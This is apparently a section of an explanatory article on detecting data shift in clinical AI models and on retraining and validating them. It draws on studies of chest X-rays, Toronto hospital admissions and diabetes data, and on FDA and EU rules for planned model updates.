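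### Detecting a shift without diagnoses

The most direct check compares a model's recent accuracy with its accuracy in validation. This requires diagnoses, which can be slow or expensive to obtain. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes an alternative that compares the model's outputs in two periods, which can be done without knowing which outputs were correct.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested this approach on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). Their network reduced each X-ray to 14 probabilities, one for each finding. A two-sample test then compared the probabilities from old and new X-rays and estimated how likely a difference at least this large would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

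The test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a measure of similarity between two patients' outputs, for example one that is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups come from the same distribution, patients from different groups are about as similar as patients from the same group, so the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the first group, 0.58 within the second and 0.55 between the two, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. To judge whether 0.08 is large, the software pools the patients, splits them at random into two new groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If ten of the 1,000 splits give 0.08 or more, the p-value is about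 0.01.

A hospital that runs the test every day should expect about four false alarms a year with a threshold of 0.01 and about 18 with a threshold of 0.05, even if nothing changes.

At small hospitals, the test misses real changes when it has few patients to compare. Kore and colleagues replaced part of the new group with X-rays of men and tested a detector that used both the network's outputs and a compressed version of each image. With 500 images in each group, the p-value never fell below 0.1, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the replacements made up 40% of the new group. A small radiology department might need months to collect that many images.

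The detector's sensitivity also depended on who the new patients were. Replacing 5% of the images with X-rays of people aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but for people over 65 it took 30%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and warn that detectors may respond more slowly to changes that affect some groups of patients.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A low p-value is evidence that the data have changed, but the change may not affect the model's accuracy. In the Mississauga X-rays, the combined detector registered the arrival of COVID-19, but the average AUROC hardly changed. The network may have ranked the new mix of patients as accurately as the old one.

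A stable AUROC doesn't prove that a shift is harmless either. AUROC doesn't change under a pure prevalence shift, and an average over 14 findings can hide a drop in one of them. When Kore and colleagues changed the balance between two hospital sites, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings changed more.

An accuracy check can become misleading if the patients change and the test sample doesn't. Suppose a hospital checks a model each month on 90 men and 10 women, and the model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women. The measured accuracy is 89%. If women come to make up 90% of patients, true accuracy falls to 81%, but the monthly check still gives 89%. The hospital could use a shift detector to find out that its test sample no longer represents its patients.

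Some harmful changes can't be detected without data on patients' outcomes. For example, a better treatment can cause a concept shift that makes the predicted risks too high, even though the model's inputs and outputs haven't changed.

Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose combining a measure of shift with measures of accuracy. For the shift, they use the population stability index (PSI). To compute it, one divides patients into groups and adds up, over the groups,

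(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of patients over 65 rises from 50% to 65%, the population stability index is 0.09, and if it rises to 70%, the index is 0.17. Al-Horani and Tadesse suggest investigating when the index is above 0.1 and retraining the model when it is above 0.2. They also recommend a review if the AUROC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope is off by more than 20%.

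Kopanitsa's four deployed systems show why more than one measure is useful. The AUROC of the system for deterioration on the ward fell by 4.9%, just short of the drop that would trigger a review, but its calibration slope would trigger one. The AUROC of the system that estimated risk from scans fell by 8%, while its slope stayed within the limit. However, the proposed thresholds are untested, and retraining whenever the PSI passes 0.2 would sometimes change a model that still works well.

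### Shifts at seven Toronto hospitals

The most detailed study of an update cycle, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads measurements in time order, to predict every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The model used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports.

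The detector chosen after trying several on artificial shifts applies the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to the network's outputs. It detected differences between age groups and between patients admitted from different places, such as nursing homes, but not between men and women.

The network transferred well from the five academic hospitals to the two community hospitals, but not in the other direction. For patients aged 65 or over, moving it from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05. Subasri and colleagues suggest the cause may be the larger share of nursing-home patients at community hospitals, or differences between city and suburb. The amount of data may also matter, since the academic hospitals supplied 2.35 times as many admissions and probably a wider range of patients.

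**Laboratory tests.** Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the detector found no shift in the model's outputs. At another hospital, the detector did register a shift when doctors changed how often they ordered BNP, used to diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer, used to rule out blood clots.

These shifts lowered the AUROC for some groups of patients. It fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP testing, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the change in D-dimer testing. The paper gives inconsistent dates for these changes. In one place it dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018, but the periods it uses to study them are the other way round.

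When Subasri and colleagues compared the COVID-19 pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, they found no shift. When they tested 14 days at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. A long comparison period can dilute a short disruption, but shortening the period leaves fewer patients to compare, which makes gradual changes harder to detect.

The way the researchers filled in missing values could make the model look better than it would be in use. They used the patient's previous measurement, or a later one if there was no previous one. A later measurement could have given the network information that a doctor wouldn't have had yet.

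### Late labels

A patient's input data are available before the outcome is known, so the newest patients are the hardest to learn from. For example, five of 100 patients might die in the first week and five more in the second. If a developer trained the model after one week and counted everyone still alive as a survivor, the model would learn a two-week death rate of 5% instead of 10%. Training only on patients whose outcome is certain would overstate the rate, because after one week the only certain outcomes are deaths. Waiting two weeks avoids both errors, but the training data are then at least two weeks old.

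Labels that must come from experts add expense as well as delay. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that was trained on scans of healthy eyes to outline structures in the eye. It failed on eyes with macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. Experts had to outline structures in diseased eyes before the researchers could fine-tune the network.

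The other network did poorly on scans from a different imaging device. The researchers used its outlines of the new scans as labels to train a second network, adding random distortions to the images during training. This can save annotation work, but the second network may also learn the first one's mistakes. Ong and colleagues illustrate the improvement with example scans, which aren't enough to judge how reliable the method is.

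In one example, new labels would address the wrong problem. Exporting the same eye scan in three file formats changed the pixels slightly, and a network that outlined the retina correctly in one format made errors in the other two. Restoring the original export settings would be simpler than retraining.

### Feedback from the model's advice

Retraining on patients whom clinicians treated because of an alarm can teach a model that the warning signs are harmless. Its alarms may then stop and return from one update to the next. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood results would deteriorate without early treatment. The model gives them a 30% risk and raises an alarm, clinicians treat them early, and only 15 deteriorate. A model retrained on these records learns that the risk is 15%. If the threshold for an alarm is 20%, the alarms stop, clinicians stop treating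 these patients early, and 30 in 100 deteriorate again. Retraining on the new records then restores the alarm.

Feedback can also make a model's errors seem correct. A sepsis alarm may lead doctors to order more tests, so they find and record more infections among flagged patients than among similar patients without an alarm. Retraining on those records would strengthen whatever pattern triggered the alarm. Al-Horani and Tadesse list this reinforcement among the main ways continually updated clinical models can fail.

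A shift detector can't distinguish these effects from a real change in the disease. Developers need at least a record of which patients triggered an alarm and what treatment they then received. Even with that record, if clinicians treat almost every flagged patient, the data contain little information about what would have happened without treatment.

### Updating the Toronto model

Subasri and colleagues first tested whether hospitals should share a model. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 compared with their other training strategies, at both academic and community hospitals. Training on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.04, so the data don't clearly favour either approach for community hospitals.

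They then adapted the models to individual hospitals by fine-tuning only the final layer, for one or ten epochs. Fine-tuning a model trained on data from the same type of hospital improved performance everywhere except at one academic hospital, which did best with a shared model that left out one of the other hospitals. Fine-tuning on more and more community data steadily reduced performance at academic hospitals, even though most of the network stayed frozen.

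To test updates over time, the researchers trained a model on data up to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. Each day, the detector compared the latest 14 days with earlier data. Updates triggered by a detected shift gave better results than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. This fits the earlier evidence that models lose accuracy unevenly when they aren't updated, so scheduled updates can happen when none is needed and miss a sudden change.

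The best settings used a p-value threshold of 0.01, samples of 1,000 admissions for the test, and training data from the previous 60 days. The best interval between updates was 120 days, which would allow only four or five updates in the 18 months. The paper doesn't fully explain how this interval interacts with the trigger.

Training on all recent admissions worked better than training only on patients for whom the model's prediction had been correct, or only on patients it had predicted would die. Keeping only the correct predictions removes the mistakes the model most needs to correct, and keeping only the predicted deaths changes the apparent death rate. Training for more epochs caused forgetting and overfitting, so an update may need a limit on training time as well as a good choice of data.

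Subasri and colleagues report that triggered updates raised the AUROC by 0.44 (standard deviation 0.02) over the unchanged model during the pandemic. This figure is hard to believe, because the unchanged model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across groups of diagnoses on test data from 2019 and 2020. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so with a gain of 0.44 the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. If the updated model had scored 0.87, the highest AUROC the paper gives for any group, the unchanged model would have scored 0.43, worse than guessing.

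The true gain may be 0.044, with the decimal point misplaced in the paper. That would fit the other results, but nothing in the paper confirms it. The paper also doesn't describe a separate period for choosing the update settings, so the researchers may have chosen them on the same 18 months they used to measure the benefit. The study is reasonable evidence that triggered updates can help, but the size of the gain is unknown.

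### How much past data to use

A model trained only on recent patients adapts quickly but learns from fewer people. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences in 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Its models used glucose-sensor data to classify weeks as high or low risk. A high-risk week had more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

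The researchers divided each of four datasets into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four ways of updating logistic regressions, which are simple statistical models that give each input one weight. A logistic regression fitted only to new data keeps nothing from the old data, so the study tests which data to use for updating rather than how a deep network forgets.

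The table gives the AUROC, the arbitrariness and the difference in sensitivity between groups. Arbitrariness reflects how often models trained on resampled versions of the same data disagree about the same week, so lower is better. The ranges cover separate analyses for sex, age, and the education and income of the child's carers.

| Data used for retraining | AUROC | Arbitrariness | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by education | Gap by income |
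|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Using only the latest batch gave a lower AUROC and less stable predictions than either method that used older data. It also widened the gaps by age, education and income. Bilionis and colleagues say this method was consistently less fair, but their figures show that it had the smallest gap by sex.

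Training on the random sample, which was the size of an average batch, matched the AUROC of training on everything. The sample serves much the same purpose as random replay, except that the model is retrained from scratch each time. It may have done better than the latest batch because it included more patients. The 496 patients were spread over 24 batches, so a batch held only about 21 on average, while the same number of weeks drawn from several batches covers more patients. Recent data alone might do much better at a hospital with thousands of patients in each batch.

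Retraining can also change the advice for a patient whose data haven't changed. Two versions of a model can each predict 80 of 100 weeks correctly and still disagree about 40, if their mistakes fall on different weeks. In this study, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped between one version and the next. Flips were somewhat more common for girls, older children and families with lower incomes or less education. AUROC can stay the same even when predictions flip, so Bilionis and colleagues recommend monitoring flips separately.

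### Checking the new version

Before releasing a new version, developers need to test it for forgetting on held-out data from earlier hospitals, older scanners and patients with rare diseases, as well as on recent data.

Comparing each new version of a model only with its predecessor can miss a gradual decline in performance. If a rule allows each version's AUROC to be up to 0.02 lower than its predecessor's, five updates that each lose 0.015 would all pass, but together they would lower the AUROC by 0.075. Also comparing each version with the original would catch this.

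If developers adjust the model after each result on the same test set, they gradually fit it to those patients, and its scores become misleadingly high. The test set also stops representing the people the hospital now treats if developers never add new patients to it.

If a released version does badly, the hospital can quickly roll back to an earlier one, but this doesn't solve the problem that prompted the update. For example, if a new scanner made the earlier version inaccurate, the hospital may have to stop using the model on that scanner's images until a better version is ready.

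### What American and European rules allow

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

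Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the planned changes and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their effects. Suitable changes, detailed in the December 2024 version, include retraining on new data from the intended patients, supporting another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan for a pneumonia detector couldn't include changing it to detect cancer.

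That version of the guidance recommends stating in advance what will trigger retraining, such as detected drift or a certain amount of new data. The manufacturer should compare each new version of the model with both the original and the previous version. If the new version fails a preset requirement because of the planned change, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. The manufacturer should also state whether it will have a rollback plan.

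A plan can cover one update for every user or different updates for different hospitals, so it could allow methods that keep separate parameters for each site. It can also propose updates that the software installs automatically, without human review. The FDA says it "will consider" such plans, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before making a significant change outside its plan, and departing from the plan can lead to enforcement action.

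The European Union has a similar arrangement. Its AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the legal requirements) when a high-risk medical AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how the Act fits with the EU's existing rules for medical devices. According to the regulatory affairs organisation RAPS, changes planned in advance and examined in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications under this guidance, and they should not count as changes to the certified device under the medical-device rules either.

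OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* explains that manufacturers must apply the two sets of rules separately to changes outside such a plan, because a change can be substantial under one and not the other. The Act also requires the Commission to write practical guidelines on substantial modifications, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Act's duties for high-risk medical devices were due to start in August 2027. In July 2026, The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to two new dates, the later of which is in August 2028.

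Change plans are still uncommon in the United States. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. That share can't be applied to all the devices on the market. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations between 1995 and June 2026, many of them from before such plans existed.

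A device can have an authorised plan for updates without learning continually. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has such a plan and has used it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer retrained the model and tested it on patients who were not in the training data. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and its performance in subgroups could not fall below the previous version's by more than a set margin. The model is "locked", meaning that it stays the same between updates. There seems to be no public count of authorised devices that update themselves continually, and it is unclear whether any do.
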